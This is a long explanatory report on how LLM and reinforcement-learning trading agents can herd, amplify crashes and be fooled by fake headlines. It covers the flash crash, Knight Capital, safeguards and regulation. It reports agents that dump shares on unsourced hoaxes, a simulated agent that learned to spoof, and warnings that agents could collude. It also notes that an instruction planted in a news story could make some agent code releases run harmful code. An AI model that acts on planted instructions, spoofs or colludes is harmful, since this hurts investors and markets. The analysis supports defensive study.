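In a simple version of such an experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and they trade one after another at a price that reflects earlier trades. If the first trader buys, the price rises from 50 to 70. Suppose the second trader's hint says the asset is worth 0. The first trader's hint evidently pointed to 100, so the two hints cancel out, and the second trader should value the asset at 50 and sell at 70. A trader who ignores the hint of 0 and buys because someone else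 did is herding.

Hansen and Lee found that the models relied mainly on their private hints and made more rational decisions than people had. They concluded that wider use of AI advice might lead to fewer bubbles. But the models could be induced to herd when the prompt explicitly told them to maximise profit and following others was the profitable choice. The models also showed some human biases.

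### Why the experiments disagree

The Federal Reserve experiment tested whether traders given different hints would copy each other. Ross and colleagues tested whether agents given the same false comments would make the same mistake. A model can do well on the first test and badly on the second, because agents that don't copy each other may still all sell if they read the same false headline.

Ross and colleagues divide the variance of the remainder into a part that comes from the model (m), a part that comes from conditions all agents share (c) and a part unique to each agent (u). The correlations are then

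same model: ρ = (m + c) / (m + c + u)

different models: ρ = c / (m + c + u)

If this is applied loosely to the averages of 0.68 and 0.40 from Begin and colleagues, shared conditions account for 40% of the variance, the model for 28% and the individual agent for 32%. Buying different models removes only the model's 28%. Private hints increase the individual part, and a false story that everyone reads increases the shared part. In the simulated market of Ross and colleagues, the main shared condition was that all agents started with the same cash and stock, so they reached their limits at similar times. Common risk rules would presumably have the same effect on real firms.

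Different prompts can make copies of one model less alike. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation between them fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. The ten copies were still equivalent to only about two independent forecasters. Varying the randomness of the answers reduced the correlation about as much, but accuracy was about four points lower.

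Agreement also depends on how clear-cut the decision is. The copies of R1 were unanimous when the fund was very weak or very strong and divided only in between. Trading agents may likewise disagree about ordinary news but all sell when a company's chief executive is reported to have been arrested. If so, a test on ordinary days would underestimate how similarly they act on the days that matter most.

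Finally, agents can become more alike by learning from the same market. The Q-learners came to redeem together because they had learned from the same defaults. Language models with fixed training don't learn in this way, but they can still react to each other through the price. The errors of Llama's copies had a correlation of 0.59 when the copies answered separately and 0.70 when they traded in a market and saw the price, although the two tests also differed in other ways. Developers who give agents a memory of past trades, or retrain them on recent prices, make it possible for many agents to learn the same response from one bad month.

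## How automated selling deepens a crash

Traders who act alike can do the most damage when they react to the price itself, because each sale lowers the price and gives the others a reason to sell. The trigger may be a loss limit, a lender demanding repayment, or a language model that treats a falling price as bad news.

### How a fall feeds on itself

Suppose bad news lowers the price of the $10 share from the earlier examples by 10 cents. The funds that own it run programs that together sell 500 shares for every cent of decline. With λ at 0.00001, 500 shares lower the price by half a cent. The first 10 cents therefore trigger sales that take off another 5 cents, which trigger sales that take off 2.5 cents, and so on. If r is the part of each fall that returns as a further fall, then

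total fall = first fall × (1 + r + r² + …) = first fall / (1 − r)

Here r is 0.5, so the multiplier is 2 and the price falls by 20 cents. If the programs sold 800 shares for each one-cent fall, r would be 0.8, the multiplier would be 5 and the price would fall by 50 cents. When r reaches 1, the price keeps falling until the sellers run out of shares or new buyers arrive.

In this example, r equals λ times the number of shares sold per dollar of decline, and λ tends to rise in a crash as market makers withdraw their offers. If λ rises by 60%, r rises to 0.8 for the funds that sell 500 shares for each one-cent decline, even if they don't change their programs. If λ doubles, r rises to 1.

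A 2026 model of AI adoption in financial markets uses the same multiplier but sets r = φρβ/λ′. Here φ is the share of investors who use AI, and ρ is the correlation between their signals. β measures how strongly a wrong price feeds back into fundamental value, for example because a company with a falling share price has to pay more to borrow. Estimates of r in the model range from 0.15 to 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger.

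Those percentages deserve little weight. The estimate of β cannot separate this feedback from ordinary learning by investors. The model also defines λ′ as price impact but puts it in the denominator, so amplification is weaker where orders move the price more, the reverse of what happens with the funds above.

### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell about 9% below its opening level and recovered most of the loss within the hour. Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, published the official account that September.

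According to their report, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini futures at 2:32 p.m. These contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500, were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's execution algorithm was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold positions only briefly, were among the first buyers. They soon began reselling the contracts, largely to each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's algorithm sold faster, although few new investors had come to buy.

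Offers to buy E-minis shrank to less than 1% of their level that morning. At 2:45:28 the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover. In a separate crisis, many automated traders stopped quoting individual shares because their own safeguards had reacted to the fall. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades.

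The causes are still disputed. The exchange's owner, CME Group, objected that the fund made less than 5% of the sales during the steepest three and a half minutes and sold more than half of its contracts while the price was recovering. In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing that contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year, but economists disagree about how much his orders mattered.

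Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and two colleagues compared transaction records from that day with those from the three days before. They found that the high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. This suggests that those traders did not start the crash. Their habit of reselling within seconds is harmless on a normal day, but it gives the market little support in a crash, when someone has to hold the contracts.

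The algorithms in the official account followed fixed rules. The episode is good evidence that automated selling and vanishing liquidity can reinforce each other, but it provides no evidence about whether programs that learn, or language models, are more dangerous than a rule to sell 9% of trading volume.

### What the published agent designs lack

Wang and Saxena address language models directly in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. They use a scheme called FARSIGHT to rate the 15 academic designs described earlier. Four of its criteria concern behaviour in a crash, and no design earned full credit on any of them.

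| What a design should do | Designs with partial credit | Designs with no credit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice warning signs | 5 | 10 |
| React without waiting for the language model | 3 | 12 |
| Contain losses | 6 | 9 |
| Recover after a crash | 7 | 8 |

TradingAgents took more than four minutes per decision in its fastest configuration, so any safeguard that relies on the model's judgement would act only after much of a crash was over.

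Some of the seven code releases have weaker safeguards than their papers describe. None enforces a loss limit or position limit outside the language model. In TradingAgents, the model writes a stop-loss level into its report, but no code acts on it. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its release contains neither. FinMem's released prompt switches off its cautious mode. ContestTrade and FinRobot also run model-written code directly on the owner's computer, so a malicious instruction in a news story could cause harmful code to run there as well as cause a bad trade.

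Claude Sonnet 5.5 did most of the code audit and could see the researchers' ratings of the papers, which may have influenced its answers. Three separate runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings. A developer who connects one of these prototypes to a broker may add the missing controls, or may assume the design already has them.

### Three models read a fake headline

Wang and Saxena then tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model 300 shares to manage and the last five minutes of prices. In half the cases they also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. They varied the recent price change, the stock and whether the position was already losing money, and asked for each decision three times.

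They also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real prices. These were a fake press release in 2000 that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes, the false AP tweet of 2013, a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon and a fake 2022 tweet from the drug maker Eli Lilly. The table shows how often each model sold.

| | DeepSeek | Gemini | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
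| Invented SEC investigation | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet | 99% | 96% | almost never |
| Pentagon report | 99% | 90% | almost never |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 25% | 97% | 0% |

When the models sold on the invented headline, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. Luna kept its shares after the AP and Pentagon reports, and its replies mostly gave the need for confirmation as the reason. Gemini's caution was less reliable. The AP tweet in the table refers to "the President". When the researchers restored Barack Obama's name, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies identified the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. Those replies apparently relied on training data about the event, which would not help against a new false report.

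The models reacted differently to falling prices alone. Luna never traded without a headline. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just opened the position, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money. These differences matter because a model that ignores prices can start a crash but cannot deepen it by selling in response to falling prices.

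### Several hundred agents in one market

The simulation covers an hour of trading, in one-second steps, in a single asset with a fundamental value of $100. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below $100, and sell at the same rate when it is above. λ starts at 0.0004 and can rise to five times that when prices have been volatile over the past minute. Each agent holds 300 shares, decides once every four minutes whether to sell, and sells with the probability measured for its model. A fall to 5% or more below fundamental value counts as a flash crash.

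With steady sales, the price falls until the value traders buy as fast as others sell:

fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80

A program with no language model that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second. The formula gives a fall of $2.50, or 2.5%, and the simulated fall was 2.6%. The formula gives a fall of 9.2% for a larger program that sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, and the simulated fall matched. Wang and Saxena chose the larger program to resemble the 2010 crash.

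Four hundred agents with 300 shares each also hold 120,000 shares. If they all sell within one four-minute cycle, they sell 500 shares a second, and the formula gives a fall of 6.25%. The simulated fall after the fake headline was about 9.6%, even though the headline reached only 14 of every 15 agents.

The gap arises because each agent sells its whole position in one second rather than steadily. Each sale lowers the price by 12 cents at the starting λ and by 60 cents once volatility has raised λ fivefold. When several agents happen to sell close together, the price drops well below the steady level before the value traders catch up, and the study records the lowest price.

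Its results for 200 agents support this explanation. If the agents sold at a steady pace, they would lower the price by only about 3%, but with DeepSeek's policy the market crashed in 92% of runs. The market never crashed when either λ no longer rose with volatility or each agent split its sale into four orders.

The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 agents.

| Shock | No agents | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
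|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| 120,000 shares sold over ten minutes | 2.6% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| 220,000 shares sold over five minutes | 9.2% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

After the headline, the agents' owners ended up 5.2% behind investors who simply held their shares.

The second and third rows involve no false information. DeepSeek's agents made the largest shock 1.9 times as deep, about what an r of 0.47 would give. The estimates for Gemini are much less certain, because they rest on only nine answers per market state and Gemini rarely sold on price alone. When the researchers resampled those answers, the share of ten-minute programs that became crashes with 800 Gemini agents ranged from zero to 100%.

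When DeepSeek's agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the largest shock deepened to 35.9%, because they could sell while the price was still falling.

### Which safeguards stopped the crash

Wang and Saxena tested three safeguards that work outside the language model or limit what it may act on. The first is a halt, which blocks new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. The second is a loss limit, which stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position, combined with a cap of 300 shares. The third lets an agent act on a headline only after a second source has confirmed it. These are the results for 400 DeepSeek agents:

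| Safeguard | Fake headline | 120,000 shares | 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The halt worked against every shock because it reacts to the price, regardless of why the agents are selling. The loss limit was slower after the headline because the agents had sold before any of them had lost much, and the market still crashed in 6% of those runs. Waiting for a second source did not help when the agents were reacting to prices. After the headline, the market crashed in 88% of runs when this check failed for half of the 400 agents.

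A loss limit has to stop the agent from trading without selling its shares. A stop-loss sells them automatically once the price reaches a set level. With a stop-loss at the same 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 out of 450 shocks. The first sales pushed the price past other agents' limits, as with the twenty funds in the first section. If all 400 agents sold within a second or two, their 120,000 shares would lower the price by about $48 even at the starting λ. The stop-loss orders also bypassed the halt. Many private investors consider a stop-loss cautious, and it may be for one investor in a deep market.

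A simulated version of the trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks was not triggered in any of 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. Under this rule, the price may not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading pauses if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. If the price stays at $100 for a minute and then falls steadily to $92 over four minutes, the five-minute average has fallen to $96.80 and the lower limit to $91.96, so the 8% fall does not reach the limit. The largest shock triggered about two pauses per run, but with DeepSeek's agents the price still fell 12.9%.

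The halt also stopped trading when there was no shock, because the agents' own trades moved the price enough to trigger it. In an hour without a shock, this happened 0.6 times on average with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. A looser threshold reduced these false alarms to 0.2 and 1.5 and still prevented nearly all of the extra fall. A real halt would probably be triggered more often, because sudden large moves are more common in real prices than in the simulation's random noise.

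Halting did not trap investors when the news was true. In a test where the asset really lost 8% of its value, agents without safeguards pushed the price about 10% below the new value. With the halt and the loss limit, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value.

### How much depends on the simulation

The main crash still occurred after most changes to the set-up. It occurred in every run with 400 agents when the three models were mixed, when the agents had five different investor personalities, and when there were twice as many value traders. In a smaller check, Luna made a fresh decision for every agent at the current simulated price, and the market crashed as often as before.

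The timing of trades made the largest difference. When each agent traded on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, though 600 crashed it in 97%. Real agents do not trade on a shared schedule, so the number needed to cause a crash is probably higher than in the main results.

The number of agents needed to crash the price also grows with the depth of the market. Selling about $12 million of the simulated asset over ten minutes lowers its price by 2.6%, so the asset resembles a thinly traded stock. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to crash the price in every run. Wang and Saxena note that this is about 1% of the agentic accounts Robinhood has reported. But those 1,500 accounts would all have to own similar amounts of the same stock, out of the thousands available on Robinhood, and react to the same headline within minutes.

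The simulation has only one asset, so nobody can sell something else or buy a related share that has become cheap. Its deliberately simple agents cannot check whether a report is true, and except in the tests with split orders, each sells everything at once. The study is a preprint, and the exact number of agents needed is its least reliable result.

### When the buyers are learning too

The simulated crashes ended because value traders followed a fixed rule that kept them buying however far the price fell. In a real market, learning programs might do some of that buying. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) examines how well such programs absorb temporary sales when several learn at once.

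The simulated market is based on data from ten US stocks. Each trading program uses deep reinforcement learning to divide its money between one stock and a risk-free asset. It receives public information, such as the company's profitability and share price, but must learn which signals predict returns and how far its own orders move the price. The benchmark is a rational trader who already knows how prices form.

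The programs learned to buy more when signals indicated higher returns and to limit their trades when they were large enough to move the price against themselves. Their trading steadied the market by making prices less sensitive to temporary sales. Rational traders would have steadied it more, and the gap grew with the number of programs or the share of wealth they controlled.

Gufler and colleagues trace this to exploration, because each program's random orders move the prices the others learn from. Suppose each rival's random orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. With λ at 0.00001, one rival adds 1 cent of noise to the price, and nine independent rivals add 3 cents. A program then needs four observations to put a 1-cent signal two standard errors above zero when it has one rival, and 36 when it has nine.

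As a result, the programs traded the wrong amounts. Those with more money reduced the share they invested by too little, and those with more competitors increased it by too much. The programs were not colluding, because they had no access to past trades and so could not punish each other.

The experiment does not include panic or false headlines, and programs that firms train in private simulators would trade less randomly in the live market. Gufler and colleagues also warn that testing a single program on fixed past prices can overstate both its profits and its benefit to the market, because such tests leave out the other programs that are learning at the same time.

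## Limits, halts and rules for automated trading

In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a halt, a loss limit and a rule about sources kept several hundred language-model agents from crashing a market. Real orders already pass through similar controls at the firm running the program, its broker and the exchange. Most of these controls check orders, positions and prices, so they work the same way whether a one-line rule or a language model generated the order.

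### From the model to the exchange

The first control is to test the program before it sends any real orders. The firm runs it in an environment cut off from the live market, first on replayed data and then on the exchange's test system, to see whether it sends valid orders and handles rejected ones. The firm then releases the program with tight limits, perhaps one stock and a few thousand dollars, and raises them if nothing goes wrong. These tests cover only one version of the program, so if it keeps learning, the version trading a month later will be untested.

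Once the program is live, software between it and the exchange checks every order. A price collar rejects orders too far from the market price, and a size cap rejects orders that are too large. For the $10 share from the earlier examples, a 5% collar would reject an order to buy at $10.60, and a cap of 10,000 shares would catch an order with an extra zero. But a program stuck in a loop could buy 5,000 shares every second without exceeding the size cap, and would own 300,000 shares after a minute. So firms also limit the number of orders per second and look for duplicates.

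A position limit would stop the loop too, as long as it counts unfilled orders. Say the limit is 10,000 shares, and the program owns 8,000 and has unfilled orders to buy another 5,000. A check on holdings alone would allow the program to order 2,000 more, and if every order fills, it will own 15,000.

A loss limit stops the program from trading once it has lost a set amount. It reacts later than the other checks because the loss has to happen first. The limit should not also sell what the program owns, as the simulated stop-loss orders showed.

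A kill switch cancels all of a trading program's waiting orders and blocks new ones. It has to run outside the program so that it works whatever the program does. It can't undo trades, so a firm that stops a program with 100,000 unwanted shares still owns them, and someone has to decide how to sell them. Stopping a market-making program also removes its quotes, as happened in many stocks in May 2010.

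An order that passes all these checks can still hit a limit at the exchange. The 5% limit for large US stocks, which the fake headline never triggered in the simulation, pauses trading in a stock for five minutes. Market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500 falls from the previous day's close. A 7% fall stops trading in all US shares for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends the trading day. After 3:25 p.m. only the 20% rule applies. The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020.

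### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital Americas was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a fault in its order router cost it more than $460 million. The router was ordinary software that followed fixed rules and learned nothing. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings, sets out what happened:

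1. The router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and did not test the function again.
2. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders. The code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied it to seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
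3. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
4. When the market opened at 9:30, retail orders switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. It could no longer tell when an order was complete, so it kept sending more.
5. Staff searched for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempted repair they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which switched on Power Peg there as well.

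In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion of short positions. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors bought and sold at distorted prices.

Knight had some of the controls described above, but none that could stop the router.

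| Control | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Comparison of orders sent with orders received | None at the router |
| Price limit | A 9.5% cap that did not cover these orders, because they arrived before the market opened |
| Position limit | $2 million on the account where the shares piled up, with no automatic link to the router |
| Firm-wide capital limit | None that could block an order |
| Monitoring | A screen that gave no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged in heavy trading |
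| Rules for shutting down | No guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |

The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. The $2 million limit would have stopped the router within about a second if Knight had connected the two. A firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped it in roughly 40 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million with the $100 million limit.

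Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks quoted prices based on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. In its compliance review, staff also mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router failed. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, less than 3% of what the firm had already lost. It was the agency's first case under a market access rule it had adopted in 2010.

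Controls can also fail because people override them. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Automatic checks blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a list of warnings about the rest, and an execution algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. European share prices fell briefly. In 2024 UK regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million.

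Hard limits of this kind should work just as well on a machine learning system, because they don't depend on why the orders are wrong. But Knight's orders were easy to recognise as an error. A program that has learned to spoof, or one that sells because many similar programs are selling, can send orders of normal size at normal prices and stay well within the limits.

### What US and European rules require

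The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted six months after the flash crash, puts the main duty on brokers, because investors reach the exchanges through them. A broker must have controls that block orders above pre-set credit or capital limits, for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The controls must also block orders that appear erroneous because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply, without noticing this drafting error.

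The rule applies no matter what produced the order, so it already covers an LLM agent that trades through a retail broker. But the limits apply to one customer or one broker at a time. In the first section's example, twenty funds each sold $50,000 of shares. Few brokers would have reason to block a sale of that size, but together the sales lowered the price by a tenth.

European Union rules cover trading algorithms as well as the orders they send. The EU's main securities law, MiFID II, and the technical standards known as RTS 6 require a firm to test each algorithm before using it and to have someone designated by senior management approve its release. The tests must show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, does not contribute to disorderly trading and still works in stressed markets. The firm also needs limits on price, size and number of messages, and a kill function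 that can cancel every waiting order on every exchange. Its monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds. At its average pace, Knight built up about $12 million of unwanted positions in that time, so alerts cannot replace automatic limits. The UK kept these standards when it left the EU.

The requirement about disorderly trading comes close to a duty toward the market as a whole. But a firm can't test how its algorithm will interact with its competitors' models, because they keep those models secret. It can test only against historical prices or rivals it simulates itself.

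MiFID II also requires exchanges to be able to halt trading after a sharp price move. Each exchange sets its own thresholds, and Europe has no single market-wide halt like the American one.

Banks also have to meet regulators' expectations for all their models, whether they use them for lending, capital or trading. US bank regulators set the precedent in 2011 with guidance that asked banks to have each model checked before use by people who did not build it, and to keep comparing its output with actual results. The guidance defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates. A program that forecasts returns clearly fits this definition, but an LLM that reads the news and answers "sell" may not.

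The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued the UK's principles in 2023. They explicitly include models with qualitative output. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, describes the principles as technology-agnostic but written with AI in mind, and says the Bank intends to build on them in 2026. In October 2025, the PRA and the chief risk officers of some of the largest firms it supervises discussed how the principles apply to machine learning, including overfitting, independent validation and continued monitoring. The principles apply to banks, so a hedge fund that runs the same model does not have to follow them.

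The EU's AI Act has little effect on trading. Its list of high-risk uses, which carry the heaviest duties, includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not trading securities. The Act does place duties on developers of general-purpose models, including documentation and, for the most capable models, an assessment of systemic risks. A bank that uses such a model to trade benefits somewhat from these duties, but the Act does not require the bank to test the trading agent it has built.

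### Models that change after approval

The rules differ in what has to happen when a model learns something new:

| Rule | Who has to comply | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Brokers | No new approval of the model, but the order limits must still work |
| MiFID II and RTS 6 | Firms that trade by algorithm | New tests and approval before a "substantial update" |
| UK model-risk principles | Banks | Continued monitoring, with independent checks in proportion to the model's importance |
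| EU AI Act | Developers of high-risk systems, which do not include trading | No new assessment for changes specified in advance |

RTS 6 sets no numerical threshold for a "substantial" update. This causes little trouble with conventional software, where a programmer makes each change deliberately. But suppose a model retrains every night and its typical order grows by 2% each time. No single change looks substantial, yet after 35 nights the typical order has doubled. A firm can catch this only if it compares each version with the last approved version instead of the previous night's.

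The AI Act's approach to high-risk systems is a possible solution, although the Act does not require it for trading. The developer describes in advance how the system may change and has those changes assessed, so that they do not need a new assessment when they occur. A trading firm could similarly approve a training procedure and set limits on order size, turnover and the kinds of order the model may send. But small changes within those limits might still combine into a harmful strategy. The spoofing agent in Byrd's simulation used only ordinary actions, each harmless by itself.

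The simplest way to comply is to prevent the model from learning while it trades. The firm instead retrains a copy, tests it and releases it as a new version. This makes the model slower to adapt to a changing market, and longer testing adds to the delay.

The supplier of a commercial language model may update it, and the new version may respond differently to the same headline even if the firm's prompt and code stay the same. Lewis Silkin reports that third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms in the Bank of England's 2026 survey rated as highly material, and that firms now negotiate over model updates in their contracts. Under RTS 6, a firm remains responsible for software it buys. The firm can ask the supplier to keep a fixed version available, but suppliers eventually retire old versions.

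US rules are also written on the assumption that a person makes any changes to a trading algorithm. A broker's employees have to register as securities traders with FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, if they are mainly responsible for designing or significantly modifying such an algorithm. If a model modifies itself, whoever designed its training is presumably responsible, but may not know what it has learned.

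### What supervisors are considering

In early 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI and called for stress tests designed around AI-driven market shocks. In her letter of 1 April, Breeden rejected the accusation. She agreed that stress tests were useful and described work on AI scenarios and on simulations of trading agents. But she wrote that financial firms did not yet appear to use generative or agentic AI in ways that would put the whole system at risk, though this could change quickly.

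Breeden (2026) took a more urgent tone in *Agents of change*, a June speech to central bankers in Portugal. She said that the existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and doubted that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes. At the speed of Knight's router, about 1,500 trades a second, a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each trade would need more than four hours to check one second of activity.

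Breeden also suggested possible safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She was not yet proposing a rule, and said simulations could explore whether such safeguards were needed. However, a news report carried by Euronext listed them among measures under consideration.

Markets already have halts that respond to falling prices, so a kill switch for AI would add the most if it could stop only the faulty models. To do that, the authorities would have to know which orders came from those models. MiFID II partly provides for this by requiring members of European exchanges to label orders from algorithms and identify the algorithm. But the label does not show which language model the algorithm relies on, so if thirty firms used the same faulty model, an exchange would see thirty different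 algorithms. Stopping all thirty could also remove market makers when they are most needed.

The simulations Breeden mentioned are part of *Project Logos* (2026), a project of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. The BIS, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. They will compare the models' choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. They want to know how the models interpret information and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. The BIS also plans to examine whether the models amplify stress and to test ways of changing their behaviour. As of June 2026 the project was still under way and the BIS had not announced any results.

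The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which is responsible for UK financial stability, initially emphasised a different danger. The summary of its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) concentrates on frontier models' ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Attackers could use this ability against banks and exchanges, and firms that hurry to repair their systems could cause failures themselves. Knight's faulty installation is an old example of a software update going wrong.

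In November the Committee paid more attention to agents. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) for that month notes that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control agents, both individually and in interacting groups. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Committee still thought agents had limited use in systemically important functions. It warned that agents could move deposits and investments faster, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond to a shortage of cash, even if every agent did what its owner intended. It called for safeguards to develop in step with the authority that firms and customers give to agents, and pointed to unresolved questions about who pays when an agent's transaction goes wrong.

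Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026) describes a letter of 28 October in which the finance minister asked the Committee to continue this work and consider the risks from frontier models and agentic applications. Legal 500 also reports that the Financial Conduct Authority told the Treasury Committee on 13 October that it was not seeking new powers over AI for now. Six days later, the Authority confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Reporting near-misses could matter because when a position limit stops a faulty trading agent in time, there is no visible loss, and without a report only the agent's owner would know of the failure.

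The Financial Stability Board opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI on 10 June. Business Quarter describes 12 practices covering management oversight, model governance, testing and incident handling. The Board cannot make law, so any effect depends on whether national regulators build the practices into their own rules and inspections. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) lists further work on AI among its priorities for 2027.

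In July 2023 the US SEC proposed a rule specific to this kind of technology. It would have required brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in their use of predictive software, such as an app that encourages customers to trade more often than is good for them. Firms objected that the definition was broad enough to include a spreadsheet, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rule would have protected individual customers but done little about agents that all sell at once.

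### Objections to new rules

The main argument against new rules is that the existing ones already apply to AI. A rule that covered only AI would have to define it, and would then treat two programs differently even if they sent identical orders, because one used a decision tree and the other a list of fixed conditions. It also would not have covered the software that failed at Knight Capital. Limits on orders and positions apply to both kinds of program and don't become outdated when the technology changes.

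The argument for technology-neutral law is persuasive for failures inside one firm. It is weaker when many firms cause harm together, since each can comply while their combined selling causes a crash. Technology-neutral law also leaves gaps where it depends on a human state of mind, as with intent in spoofing cases, or on contact between people, as with agreement in cartel cases.

Another objection to halts is that traders who expect the market to close have a reason to sell before it does, and their selling makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide halt that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On the first trading day, prices fell 5%, and within minutes of the restart the fall reached 7%. The same thing happened even faster three days later, and regulators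 suspended the rule that evening. Hui Chen and three colleagues later used a mathematical model to show how this can happen. In the model, investors who have bought with borrowed money sell as the threshold approaches, because they can't reduce their risk once trading stops.

Halts can also spread trouble to other markets. A fund that has to repay a lender by the end of the day and can't sell its halted shares will sell something else. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused individual stocks and exchange-traded funds nearly 1,300 times. With so many shares paused, traders could not tell what the funds holding them were worth, and some funds briefly traded far below the value of their holdings.

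Market-wide halts worked better in the United States in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reported the next year that the four halts had worked as intended and found no significant magnet effect. The exchanges were judging their own system, but the wider gap between the American thresholds probably helps. After the first halt, prices must fall another six percentage points to trigger the second. In China the gap was two points, and the second halt closed the market for the day.

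The magnet effect is a reason for caution about the simulated results on language-model agents. Those agents reacted only to headlines and prices, so they couldn't rush to sell before a halt. A real agent could read the exchange's rules, and a reinforcement learner could learn by trial and error that selling early is profitable. Keeping the threshold secret would reduce the incentive to sell early, but it would also make it harder for honest traders to plan for a halt.

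Sceptics also point out that nobody has shown that AI trading harms the financial system. The survey figures support them, since only 2% of firms reported agents with broad autonomy. Even officials who worry about the risks have been reluctant to ask for new rules. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, but asked for no new regulations. As with collusion, the lack of evidence is only partly reassuring while outsiders can't tell which trades came from AI, and a regulator that waits for proof may not have it until a crash happens.

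Enforcing existing rules better might prevent more harm than adding new ones. The SEC found that Knight had traded without the controls required by the market access rule since the rule took effect in July 2011. It brought its case only after Knight's router failed more than a year later.

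## Bringing private trading objectives into line with market stability

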